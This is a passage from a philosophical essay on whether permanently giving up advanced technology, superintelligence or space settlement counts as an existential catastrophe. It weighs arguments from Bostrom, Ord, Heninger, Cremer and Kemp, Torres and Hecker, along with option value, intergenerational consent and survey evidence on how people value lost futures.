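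Alexander's 50 per cent combines extinction with economic collapse like Venezuela's, which was terrible for its people but which a country can recover from. He does not give a separate probability for extinction without AI, so we cannot compare this figure directly with his 20 per cent. One critic also objected that his evidence was mostly about slower progress and rising costs, which are not signs of collapse.

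Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, replied that the consequences need not be so dramatic. Past restrictions on particular technologies, such as nuclear power, let the rest of society carry on much as before. He agreed that the problems Alexander raised were real, but thought none of them came close to creating a 50 per cent chance of death or dystopia within a century. He expected research outside AI to continue, and was especially hopeful about nuclear fusion and space settlement. This is a good defence of the no-superintelligence civilization, which gives up one field and advances in the others. It is a weaker defence of the 2010 civilization, because Heninger relies on progress in other fields to keep improving people's lives.

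*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online post, argues that society would not stay the same even if its technology did, but that stopping is not always more dangerous than progress, so people have to compare the risks in each case. For example, bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so doctors limited to the drugs of 2010 would gradually lose the ability to cure infections they can cure now. A civilization trying to stay at the 2010 level would have to keep developing new drugs just to remain as healthy as it was, and some of that research could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

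## Permanence, free choice and open options

People who freely give something up can usually change their minds, so it is hard for a choice to be both free and permanent. Suppose a civilization has a 1 per cent chance of reversing its decision in each century. The probability that the decision is still in force after *n* centuries is:

*P = 0.99ⁿ*

If civilizations that gave up advanced technology or space settlement each had a 1 per cent chance per century of reversing that choice, half would do so within about 7,000 years. Some 37 per cent would hold out for 10,000 years, one in 23,000 for 100,000 years, and practically none for a million. For a civilization to have an even chance of holding out for a billion years, its chance of reversal would have to be below about one in 14 million per century.

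The average wait is 10,000 years, and Bostrom calls even several million years brief. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a 10,000-year wait would put about two millionths of them out of reach. By this measure, a civilization that can always reverse its decision has probably lost very little.

The civilization must still survive until it reverses its choice. If *d* is the chance of a fatal disaster per century and *r* is the chance of reversal per century, the probability that the disaster comes first is roughly *d*/(*d* + *r*). If *r* is 1 per cent, this probability is about 1 per cent for a farming civilization facing Ord's natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. It is 17 per cent for a civilization with 2010 technology and a risk of 1 in 500 per century, and about 90 per cent if the risk is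 0.1 per cent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example.

The chance of reversal may also fall as a way of life becomes a habit. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first century, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third, and so on. About 85 per cent of civilizations would then keep to their decision for the whole billion years. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the culture never changes, and otherwise expects a reversal within a few million years, should think that the decision forfeits about a tenth of the future's expected value if value is linear. That is a serious risk, but far below the 50 or 90 per cent that Greaves suggests as the threshold for an existential catastrophe.

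### Why Bostrom expects plateaus to end

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, looked for something that could hold technology permanently at a level not far above today's. The laws of physics seem to permit much more. Difficulty alone would only slow people down, as long as they could divide the work into feasible steps. Some systems may be too complex to build by trial and error, but this barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route at once. That leaves a decision to stop, which has to meet four conditions:

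1. Enough people become unwilling to continue, although innovation now seems almost unstoppable.
2. The decision applies worldwide, and no country or underground movement carries on.
3. Nobody overturns it for tens of thousands of years or more.
4. Whatever brings all this about does not itself transform the human condition.

The mind-control regime that Bostrom imagined in 2002 may not meet the fourth condition, because a government that could control everyone's motives might already have changed human life so much that the result would count as posthuman.

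Bostrom also proposed a *technological completion conjecture*. He suggested that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If they neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He did not insist that the conjecture is strictly true. It would be false if some capability were too difficult ever to reach, or if people never developed something they could have, even though research continued.

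The no-superintelligence civilization would have to be the second kind of exception. As its computers and knowledge of the brain improved, building a superintelligence would become easier, so the chance of a reversal would probably rise over time. The farming civilization avoids this problem because it has given up most research. The Earth-only civilization is also consistent with the conjecture, since people can have a capability and never use it.

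### Past cases of giving up a technology

Heninger, who replied to Scott Alexander's predictions of decline, collected cases in which societies held a technology back. His main example is nuclear power in the United States. Regulation became steadily stricter in the 1970s, and no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until Vogtle 3 in Georgia in 2023. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, which contributed to the gap. The decision did not last, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner would restart it.

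Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven large fleets across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. The court then ended these state expeditions, but Chinese merchants continued to trade overseas, often illegally. Heninger estimates that ending the expeditions delayed colonialism by about 50 years. Portuguese ships reached India in 1498 and China in 1513.

Japan is the most famous example of a country said to have given up an advanced technology. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and within decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then largely returned to the sword for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns. Historians have doubted much of this. The shoguns restricted gunmaking, but regional lords kept their arsenals, and David Howell has described how farmers used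 guns against wild boar and other pests. Armies also had little need of new weapons after the civil wars ended in 1615. Japan began to rearm soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

Foreign ships played a large part in both Asian cases. In a shorter essay also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom describes a general pattern in which one country stopped developing and others kept going until they could invade it or force it to reform. A worldwide relinquishment would have no such competitors. It might be the policy of what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which new surveillance technology might also protect from revolt. A worldwide relinquishment could therefore probably last longer than these cases suggest. They are also poor evidence that one could last by free choice, since each covered only part of the world and none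 lasted even 300 years.

### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

Matthew Barnett thinks an indefinite pause in AI development would become harder to enforce every year. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so if governments made computer hardware ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation needed. They come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would require governments to police what people now regard as free speech. Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from refusing to cooperate, and he expects the profits from advanced AI to be much larger. He concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he says he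 is uncertain.

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* refers to Barnett's argument and adds that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) is more doubtful that any such system could work. It argues that the great powers would not trust each other enough to stop or to open their laboratories to inspection, and that nobody could force a large state to comply. A pause that did work would involve worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

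Heninger replies that regulators could easily intervene in chip production because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and that algorithms would improve much more slowly once money and talent had moved elsewhere. He also doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because an institution can survive for a thousand years only if it persuades each new generation that it is worth keeping. Coercion will not preserve an institution if even its own elite stops believing in it.

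This is a good reply about the next century, but even a popular ban has to withstand dissenters. Suppose a billion people live under a ban at any time, each for a hundred years, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of secretly defeating it in their lifetime. Somebody would succeed about once every 100,000 years on average. Wide agreement can therefore keep a ban going for a very long time, but a ban that lasts a billion years would need near-perfect enforcement or an obstacle that no small group could overcome.

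*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a reason people might want such enforcement anyway. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, physicists might have discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long or removed all the world's glass and metal.

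Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way,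 and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom calls relinquishment in its general form an "exceedingly unpromising" solution. People would have to stop inventing things almost everywhere, and if they did, the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper laser enrichment of uranium, and he supports developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He argues that a general solution would require strong global governance and policing good enough to stop any individual anywhere, which in some cases would mean watching everyone all the time.

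If Bostrom is right, the threat of a police state is an objection to continued invention as well as to relinquishment, because a civilization that keeps inventing may eventually need more surveillance than one that bans a single technology. Inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence know roughly what to look for, whereas a defence against unknown civilization-destroying technologies has to cover everything. Neither kind of surveillance is safe. Bostrom warned in 2013 that a system able to monitor the whole population could itself lead to permanent stagnation under a repressive regime.

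### Why giving up AI makes permanence harder

Past regimes have ended for many reasons. Rulers die and their successors want something else, soldiers and officials stop obeying, rivals invade, and documents are open to new interpretations. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that AGI could remove most of these causes:

1. A digital mind does not age, and people can store exact copies of it. They can correct errors in the copies, as computers already do with ordinary data.
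2. The founders of an institution could therefore preserve a detailed account of their values, along with minds that understand how to apply it to new cases.
3. AGI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the institution would not depend on the loyalty of human beings.
4. Copies in many places would protect it against local disasters, and comparison with the originals would reveal any drift in its goals.

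They concluded that such an institution could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It would first need more power than everyone who might oppose it, and its designers would need to know how to give an AGI the goals they intended. The argument shows that lock-in would be feasible but doesn't show that anyone will attempt it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* outlines a similar procedure, in which decision-makers write a constitution, align an AGI with the goal of enforcing it, and then give the AGI the power to do so.

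So a civilization that gives up AI also gives up the best means anyone has proposed of making a decision permanent. The test civilizations differ in this respect:

| Civilization | What it would take to resume | What could make the choice permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Centuries of rebuilding | Lost knowledge, exhausted mines or early extinction |
| 2010 | Decades of research | A world government that relies on human guards and officials |
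| No-superintelligence | Little, and less as other research advances | AI of roughly human ability that enforces the ban |
| Earth-only | Building ships its engineers can already design | A superintelligence with orders to stop anyone leaving |

The civilizations that keep the most technology could most easily resume what they gave up, but they could also best enforce their decision to give it up. The farming civilization has almost no power to enforce anything. If it stays as it is, the most likely reason is that its descendants no longer know how to do otherwise, in which case they would not be choosing to stay in any ordinary sense.

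### The argument from option value

Some people would object to permanently giving up advanced technology or space settlement without claiming to know that either is good. They appeal to option value, the value of keeping choices available until more is known. We may be wrong about which futures are best, and later generations may understand the question better, but they can act on what they learn only if we have left them the means. On this view, closing their options would be the catastrophe, whichever future we chose for them.

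Bostrom illustrates the danger with a perfectly reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, he writes, they would still face an existential risk, because the future that seemed most desirable at that moment might be dismally flawed. Similarly, the founders of the four test civilizations agree with each other and understand the alternatives fairly well, but they could still be wrong.

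A simple calculation shows what a permanent choice can cost. Suppose that expansion is worth 100 if it turns out to be good and −100 if it turns out to be bad, that staying on Earth is worth 0, and that people think there is a 40 per cent chance that expansion is good. If they have to decide now, expanding has an expected value of:

*0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20*

They should therefore stay. But if they can wait until they know the answer, they will expand only if it is good, so their expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40. A binding vow to stay would lose those 40 points, even though staying is their best guess. A binding decision to expand would be worse because it would lower the expected value to −20.

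This benefit depends on how well later generations judge. If they act on their conclusion and are right only 80 per cent of the time, the expected value of waiting falls from 40 to 20. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, it falls to zero. Keeping every option open is also no benefit if people become more cruel in the meantime. Bostrom therefore wants future people to have better judgement, better global coordination and more powerful technology, and to get there without corrupting their values.

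In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a long reflection as the second of three stages for humanity. The first is to reach *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, and the last is to pursue whatever future seems best after the reflection. During the reflection, people would go on with their lives, and philosophy would be only part of the work. Ord does not expect everyone to agree in the end, and he thinks the time would be well spent because the stakes are so high.

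A long reflection would have to solve the same problems as any other long pause. Somebody would have to prevent an impatient minority from leaving for the stars or building a superintelligence, and an authority strong enough to do that might decide never to end the reflection. If the reflection does end, the first irreversible step will also close off options. People may choose better after a thousand years of reflection, but they could still be mistaken.

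### Whether expansion is just as irreversible

Option value does not automatically favor advanced technology or space settlement. Once ships have left for distant stars at close to the speed of light, nobody can call them back, and their passengers' descendants may eventually be too numerous and powerful for Earth to influence. Creating a superintelligence that people cannot switch off would be equally irreversible. Forethought lists developments that may occur within our lifetimes and could have extremely persistent effects, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the widespread design of new beings. Most of these are developments that some advocates of relinquishment want to prevent.

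Supporters of restrictions on AI have used the same argument. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain dangerous AI. Because researchers understand AI development so poorly that nobody may recognize the point of no return, he recommends that governments act early to preserve the option of stopping. He expects these measures to cost relatively little now. Governments that followed this advice could still choose to build superintelligence later.

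Delaying space settlement is easier to reverse than carrying it out, though. People who stay on Earth and keep the ability to build spacecraft can still leave next century, but colonists cannot undo the settlement of the galaxy. Delaying superintelligence is also easier to reverse than building it, as long as a ban leaves people able to resume the research. On option value alone, a reversible delay is therefore better than either a permanent ban or an early, irreversible expansion. No delay is perfectly reversible, since some galaxies pass out of reach and a disaster may strike at any time, but over a few thousand years these losses are small for a civilization that has made itself reasonably safe.

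Closing options is not always a catastrophe. If it were, humanity would suffer one even by choosing the best possible future and making it secure. Bostrom regards it as an existential success if humanity dies out at the physical end of the universe after achieving a reasonably large part of its potential, although it then has no options left. Gaining an option can also be dangerous. Bostrom suggests that a wise humanity would ideally be able to end its own existence painlessly, in the unlikely case that it decided this was best, but that this ability would be beneficial only if people were already wise enough not to use it by mistake. Someone who rejects superintelligence can likewise argue that the option to build it would be beneficial only if people already had that wisdom.

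The argument is therefore strongest if there is some chance that the forgone future would be very good. Nobody has to be confident of this. In the calculation above, people who thought expansion was probably bad still lost a great deal by ruling it out. But the argument will not persuade someone who is certain that no future can be better than a billion good years on Earth, because they have nothing to gain from further options.

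### Contentment without knowledge of the alternatives

The people of the test civilizations are content, but people can be content because they do not know what they are missing. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in that society, yet only 2.5 per cent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. Philosophers call wishes that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances *adapted preferences*, and many doubt that satisfying them is enough for a good life.

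Bostrom's *Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* applies this idea to ageing and death, represented by a dragon that eats thousands of people every day. *Nick Bostrom*, an online introduction to his work, explains that people who cannot change a terrible situation may console themselves with stories about why it is normal or even good. If they later get the chance to change it, the same stories may lead them to defend it. A contented person in the 2010 civilization who says that death gives life its meaning might be wise or might be telling such a story.

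In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster suggested that a preference is suspect if a person holds it *because* the alternative is out of reach. The preferences of the test civilizations' founders are not suspect in this way, since they turned down things they could have had. Nor are those of later generations in the Earth-only civilization, who could leave whenever they wished. The preferences of the farmers' great-grandchildren may be, because they have never been able to choose anything else. They might still be right to prefer farming, but their preference is weaker evidence of that than their ancestors' choice was.

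Requiring people to experience every alternative before we take their contentment seriously would be too strict. Nobody alive today knows what it is like to live for 10,000 years or to have a much larger mind, and Bostrom himself thinks we may be unable to imagine the best outcomes. If such ignorance made a preference worthless, the preference to become posthuman would be worthless too. Technology can also manufacture contentment. If a population had redesigned its own brains to be satisfied with life in space, its satisfaction would be even less reliable evidence than the farmers' contentment.

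A civilization could reduce the doubt by teaching its children honestly about what earlier generations gave up, letting some of them try the alternatives where that is safe, and asking each generation to decide again. The Amish practice of adult baptism has some of these features, though their limited schooling makes it an imperfect model. But each of these measures also increases the chance that people will change their minds, so the steps that make us more certain that people want to stay as they are give us less reason to call their decision permanent.

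### Whether one generation can bind the rest

If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, the founders are only about one in ten million of those who will live with their decision. The others cannot consent to it in advance. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation has the right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he used mortality tables to calculate that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that period. Under Jefferson's rule, a renunciation would have to be renewed more than 50 million times in a billion years.

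Bostrom suggests that people may have a duty as custodians to preserve what their ancestors gave them and pass it on. This is an argument against founders who burn their scientific libraries, but much less so against those who keep the books and decline to build what they describe. It could also be an argument against settlers and engineers, because children born on an interstellar ship did not agree to the journey, and nobody born after the creation of a superintelligence could choose to live in a world without one.

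A generation cannot avoid making some decisions for its descendants, and not every lost option wrongs them. Few people would say that destroying the last samples of the smallpox virus would wrong later generations. Later generations have a reasonable complaint when the lost option might have mattered a great deal to them and the earlier generation could have achieved its own aims without removing it. For example, a generation that wants to live simply on Earth can do so without preventing anyone else from leaving.

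A generation that promises to give up advanced technology or space settlement binds only itself. To bind its descendants, it would have to do something more, such as destroy knowledge, exhaust resources or set up an authority that punishes those who disagree. The descendants may never notice the restriction if they want what their ancestors wanted. But if some of them wanted to resume development or settlement and could not, the civilization would no longer satisfy the stipulation that its people chose freely. It would be closer to the enforced dystopias in Ord's classification, even if the generation that made the promise had been unanimous.

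## The charge that the classification expresses expansionist values

Lost value, early extinction and closed options are reasons not to give up advanced technology or space settlement forever, but they do not by themselves show that doing so belongs in the same category as human extinction. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that theorists classify it that way because of their own values, which most people do not share. Both worked in the field when the first version appeared in 2021, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

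They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. One is the total view. Another is transhumanism, the view that we should explore posthuman ways of living, for example with much longer lives or much greater intelligence. The last is strong longtermism, the view that in at least some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the far future. Their argument has roughly this form:

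1. The standard definitions count a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, or the loss of most of the future's possible value, as an existential catastrophe.
2. They therefore put a billion sustainable and equitable years without major technological progress in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war.
3. Only people who accept transhumanism, the total view and strong longtermism have good reason to class these together.
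4. Few people accept all three.
5. Researchers who want to protect humanity as a whole should not build the contested values of a small group into their basic concepts.
6. They should therefore study extinction and other disasters separately from the question of what kinds of society are good.

### Which values the classification needs

Classifying permanent stagnation with extinction does not imply that they are equally bad. But Bostrom also writes that stagnation is "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, because both may involve similarly enormous losses. On the total view with linear value, the losses are practically identical, since a billion years on Earth would contain only a tiny fraction of the life that space could support. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right that some theorists treat the two outcomes as almost equally bad. They are less accurate when they say that a failure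 to spread beyond Earth is an existential risk under the original definition, because an Earth-only civilization could be technologically mature, and Bostrom's criteria for stagnation would then not apply to it.

The history of the field supports their account of where the definitions came from. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide that history into three waves. The first, in the early 2000s, was openly transhumanist. The second, which grew out of the effective altruism movement after 2009, was longtermist. Researchers in the third study how global systems fail and are less interested in ethics. Still, people can use a concept without sharing the beliefs of those who invented it.

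The classification needs fewer beliefs than Cremer and Kemp suggest. It does not require strong longtermism, which is a view about what we ought to do. Someone could think that stagnation would be an immense loss and still deny that anyone has to make sacrifices to prevent it. Transhumanism is not essential either, because Bostrom's lower estimate for life in space counts only ordinary biological people. The classification depends mainly on the belief that many more good lives would make the future enormously better.

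For some of the test civilizations, even that belief is unnecessary. In the farming civilization, many children die whom medicine could save, which is a grave loss on almost any moral view. Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence considers only people alive today. On its most optimistic assumptions, people in the 2010 civilization would lose more than 90 per cent of the years they might have lived. That argument depends on a transhumanist hope for very long lives, but not on the total view or on concern for the far future.

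Unlike the farmers, the Earth-only civilization can have every cure, every science and very long lives. Its people might even keep the option of leaving. Someone who still calls their choice a catastrophe must think it matters greatly how many people live well, or how much of the universe they use. The charge of expansionism is therefore much stronger here than in the farmers' case.

### "Catastrophe" as a description and as a judgement

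Bostrom replies to the claim that his definition contains a hidden preference for expansion by saying that his criteria for stagnation are purely descriptive, and that an existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. On this reading, a contented people could accept that they had suffered an existential catastrophe without feeling insulted.

But other parts of the same paper make the term hard to use so neutrally. Bostrom explains that a risk is a prospect people evaluate negatively, so calling stagnation a risk already counts it as bad. He places existential risks among those of at least "crushing" severity, meaning that they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life. Yet life in the 2010 civilization is no worse than life was in 2010, and probably a good deal better, since its people are at peace. Its quality of life has fallen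 only in comparison with what it might have become. Bostrom also recommends maximizing the chance of an "OK outcome", which he defines as any outcome without an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of peace and contentment at the technological level of 2010 would not count as one.

People can also choose a factual criterion because of a value judgment. Doctors define obesity by a ratio of weight to height, which anyone can measure, but they chose the threshold because of its connection with illness. If people above it turned out to be just as healthy, doctors would have a reason to move it. Similarly, Bostrom chose technological maturity because he thinks a mature civilization could create outcomes of great value, and he calls permanently losing that opportunity "a prima facie enormous loss". Someone who disagrees about that value has no reason to use technological maturity as the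 criterion.

The term "existential catastrophe" can change meaning partway through an argument. Someone might argue that the 2010 civilization never reaches maturity, so by definition it suffers an existential catastrophe, and that existential catastrophes are terrible, so we must prevent it. The first step uses the term in its factual sense and the second in its ordinary sense. The gap is obvious if we use a neutral label such as "permanent non-maturity". Nobody would deny that the 2010 civilization suffers this, but nobody would conclude from the label alone that it must be prevented. Bostrom does not make this mistake, since he argues separately that the loss is great, but readers who know only the definition may easily make it.

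Moral uncertainty does not quite justify the label either. Bostrom suggests that if we are unsure whether an event would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we should treat it as bad when deciding what to do. His example is a loss of biodiversity that affects nobody. But deep ecologists, and some people who fear the spread of suffering, think that a permanent limit on human expansion might be very good. Anyone who takes these views seriously must accept that such a limit might be good, so Bostrom's rule does not apply.

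### Ord's open definition of potential

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe refers to humanity's long-term potential, without naming technological maturity as the goal. He leaves people to work out what that potential is during the long reflection. It seems that someone who hopes for a peaceful Earth could accept this definition, as could someone who hopes for a settled galaxy.

Cremer and Kemp answer that these values reappear in Ord's examples. The last chapter of *The Precipice* discusses life among the stars at length, and the book treats an unrecoverable collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe. They point out that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality may not find a long future without industry abhorrent. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can see its values and reject them, whereas an abstract definition may contain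 values that its author has not noticed.

Their second answer is that nobody can identify threats to something undefined, so people need some idea of their potential to know whether they are safe enough to begin the long reflection. This objection is too strong. Parents can protect a child's future without knowing what career will suit her, because being alive, healthy and educated helps in almost any career. Cremer and Kemp concede something similar when they say that nearly everybody would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter.

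Relinquishment is a harder case for Ord, because people disagree about whether it removes good futures or secures one. If the outcome of the long reflection is open, humanity could conclude that a good life on Earth is enough, and giving up further progress earlier would then have lost little. Ord can reply, correctly, that making an irrevocable decision before the reflection is a large gamble. That is a good reason not to make it, but it supports calling the decision reckless more than it supports counting the resulting civilization as a dystopia in advance.

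The definition can also restrict which policies people consider. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) described a trap in which humanity must either develop extremely dangerous technologies, perhaps under constant surveillance, or stop and thereby suffer an existential catastrophe. They saw no convincing analysis showing that existing technology and better use of resources would be insufficient to protect people, and asked why people could not develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without developing everything else. They also noticed that researchers were more willing to restrict dangerous biology than AI, and suspected that this was because AI, unlike experiments on dangerous viruses, is central to the techno-utopian future.

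Later events weaken this suspicion. By 2025 some of the people most worried about existential risk, including MIRI's leaders, were campaigning to prohibit superintelligence. MIRI's leaders would consider a permanent ban an enormous loss, so they ask for a halt that can end. The definition did not prevent them from supporting a halt, though it probably helps explain why they do not want a permanent one.

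### Torres on potential and longtermism

Torres raised the difficulty about potential in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), several years before Cremer and Kemp. A transhumanist may think that humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness instead of economic output. Torres concludes that no "facts of the matter" could settle the dispute.

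Disagreement alone does not prove this, since people also disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals, and many philosophers think that question has a correct answer. But even if there is a correct answer about humanity's potential, nobody has a method for finding it that all sides accept. People using a definition that depends on the answer will therefore classify the same future differently.

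Torres also shows that replacing "potential" with "human extinction" would not remove the need for values. If our descendants evolved over millions of years into a wiser, healthier and kinder species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe. In a second case, engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. It copies itself, becomes superintelligent, kills all humans and goes on to enjoy a magnificent future in space. Intelligent life from Earth would have survived and prospered, so a definition that counts only the potential of such life might miss the catastrophe.

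Torres, who later became one of the best-known critics of longtermism, argued in the essay *Against Longtermism* (2021) that longtermists take humanity's potential to mean a vast posthuman civilization in space, and value it so highly that the suffering of people alive today can seem trivial. Torres also argued that pursuing this future would require the technologies that most endanger us. Cremer and Kemp cite Torres and the philosopher Peter Singer for the related worry that almost any action could seem justified if it improved humanity's chance of expanding beyond Earth.

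This worry is most serious if people believe they should always maximize expected value. Bostrom calls his rule about existential risk a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims, and most moral theories forbid some ways of producing good results. Still, classing contented stagnation as a catastrophe could make people who peacefully decline to develop a technology look like a threat that others are entitled to remove. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes an example of justified pre-emptive force, but the target is a country that insists on developing a dangerous technology. Someone who took the classification too literally might think the same justification applies to a country that refuses to develop a technology.

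### Hecker on technology as destiny

Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a doctoral thesis in political thought, reached a similar criticism through Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, three philosophers who wrote about technology in the shadow of nuclear weapons. Hecker reconstructs the reasoning of existential risk researchers roughly as follows:

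1. With enough technology, people could prevent any natural disaster from killing everyone.
2. If a natural disaster does kill everyone, it is therefore because people failed to prepare.
3. Anything that permanently stops technological progress is itself an existential catastrophe, even if the fatal disaster comes much later.
4. New technology is also the greatest source of danger, so the main task is to develop technologies in the safest order.

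Hecker concludes that in this literature "the end of technological development" and "existential catastrophe" mean practically the same thing. On Hecker's reading, the future becomes a technical problem to optimize, and politics and ethics matter only as means of solving it. People no longer ask what kind of life they want, because the goal of survival already determines the answer.

The two expressions are not really equivalent. Technological development would also end if humanity reached technological maturity, which Bostrom regards as a success. It could continue through an existential catastrophe, for instance if machines without consciousness replaced us and kept inventing. The third step is also doubtful on the timescales most people care about, because a civilization that stopped after learning to deflect asteroids might survive for a very long time.

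Heidegger's broader criticism is harder to answer. He thought modern technology leads people to see everything, including themselves, as a stock of resources to be used. Some of Bostrom's writing fits this description well. He values mature technology because it would allow a more efficient use of matter, energy, space and time "for the creation of value", and he called an earlier paper on delayed space settlement *Astronomical Waste*. People who think of stars in this way will see an unsettled galaxy as a loss, but others may not.

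Bostrom could reply that he values the lives and not the machinery, just as a hospital manager who counts empty beds does not think that patients exist to fill them. The reply is fair, but the hospital's patients already exist, and the people who might live around other stars do not. The total view and person-affecting views disagree about whether it is a loss if those people never exist, and Heidegger does not settle that disagreement. His position also implies more than most opponents of expansion would accept. Hecker explains that Heidegger saw even concern for the survival of the species as an expression of the wish to master everything, so Heidegger would have to be just as suspicious of a telescope built to warn people about asteroids.

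### What people think about lost futures

Cremer and Kemp offer only indirect evidence that their opponents' values are rare. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which the total view usually belongs. But no moral theory had a majority in that survey, and only slightly more philosophers favoured deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. Because that survey covered only members, it doesn't measure how many other people would agree with the association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows that number.

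Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how much people care about a lost future. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Those who chose the second found extinction *uniquely bad*, because they thought losing the last fifth of humanity, and the future with it, was worse than losing the first four fifths.

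The researchers varied the description. Some participants read about zebras instead of people, or about people becoming sterile instead of dying. Others read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last version, humanity would enjoy a very long future if it survived, after a period of recovery if necessary, with no wars, crime or depression and with people much happier than today. The percentages who found extinction uniquely bad were:

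| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

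The samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 students and 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. The differences from the first version were all statistically significant among the British and American adults, except for sterility in the American sample.

The first row supports Cremer and Kemp, because people who work on existential risk or give it priority clearly judge extinction differently from the public. The last row counts against them, because most participants who read that the future would be very good thought that losing it was worse than the deaths of most people alive. So part of the disagreement seems to be about what the future will be like, or whether people are thinking about it at all, rather than about basic values. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, participants on average expected the future to be about as good as the present,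 and those who expected it to be better judged extinction to be worse.

None of this shows that people would regard a contented Earth as a catastrophe. In the experiment's very good future, humanity returns to its original size after the disaster and lives happily for a very long time. That future does not include space settlement, new technology or a larger population. The Earth-only civilization would have everything it does include, and the 2010 civilization might have most of it. The participants may therefore have been defending a kind of future that Bostrom's criteria class as stagnation.

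Another answer from the American sample is more relevant to the total view. Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), the average was 4.45, barely above the midpoint of 4. If people are this unsure that adding one happy person improves the world, they probably do not all believe that adding trillions would improve it overwhelmingly.

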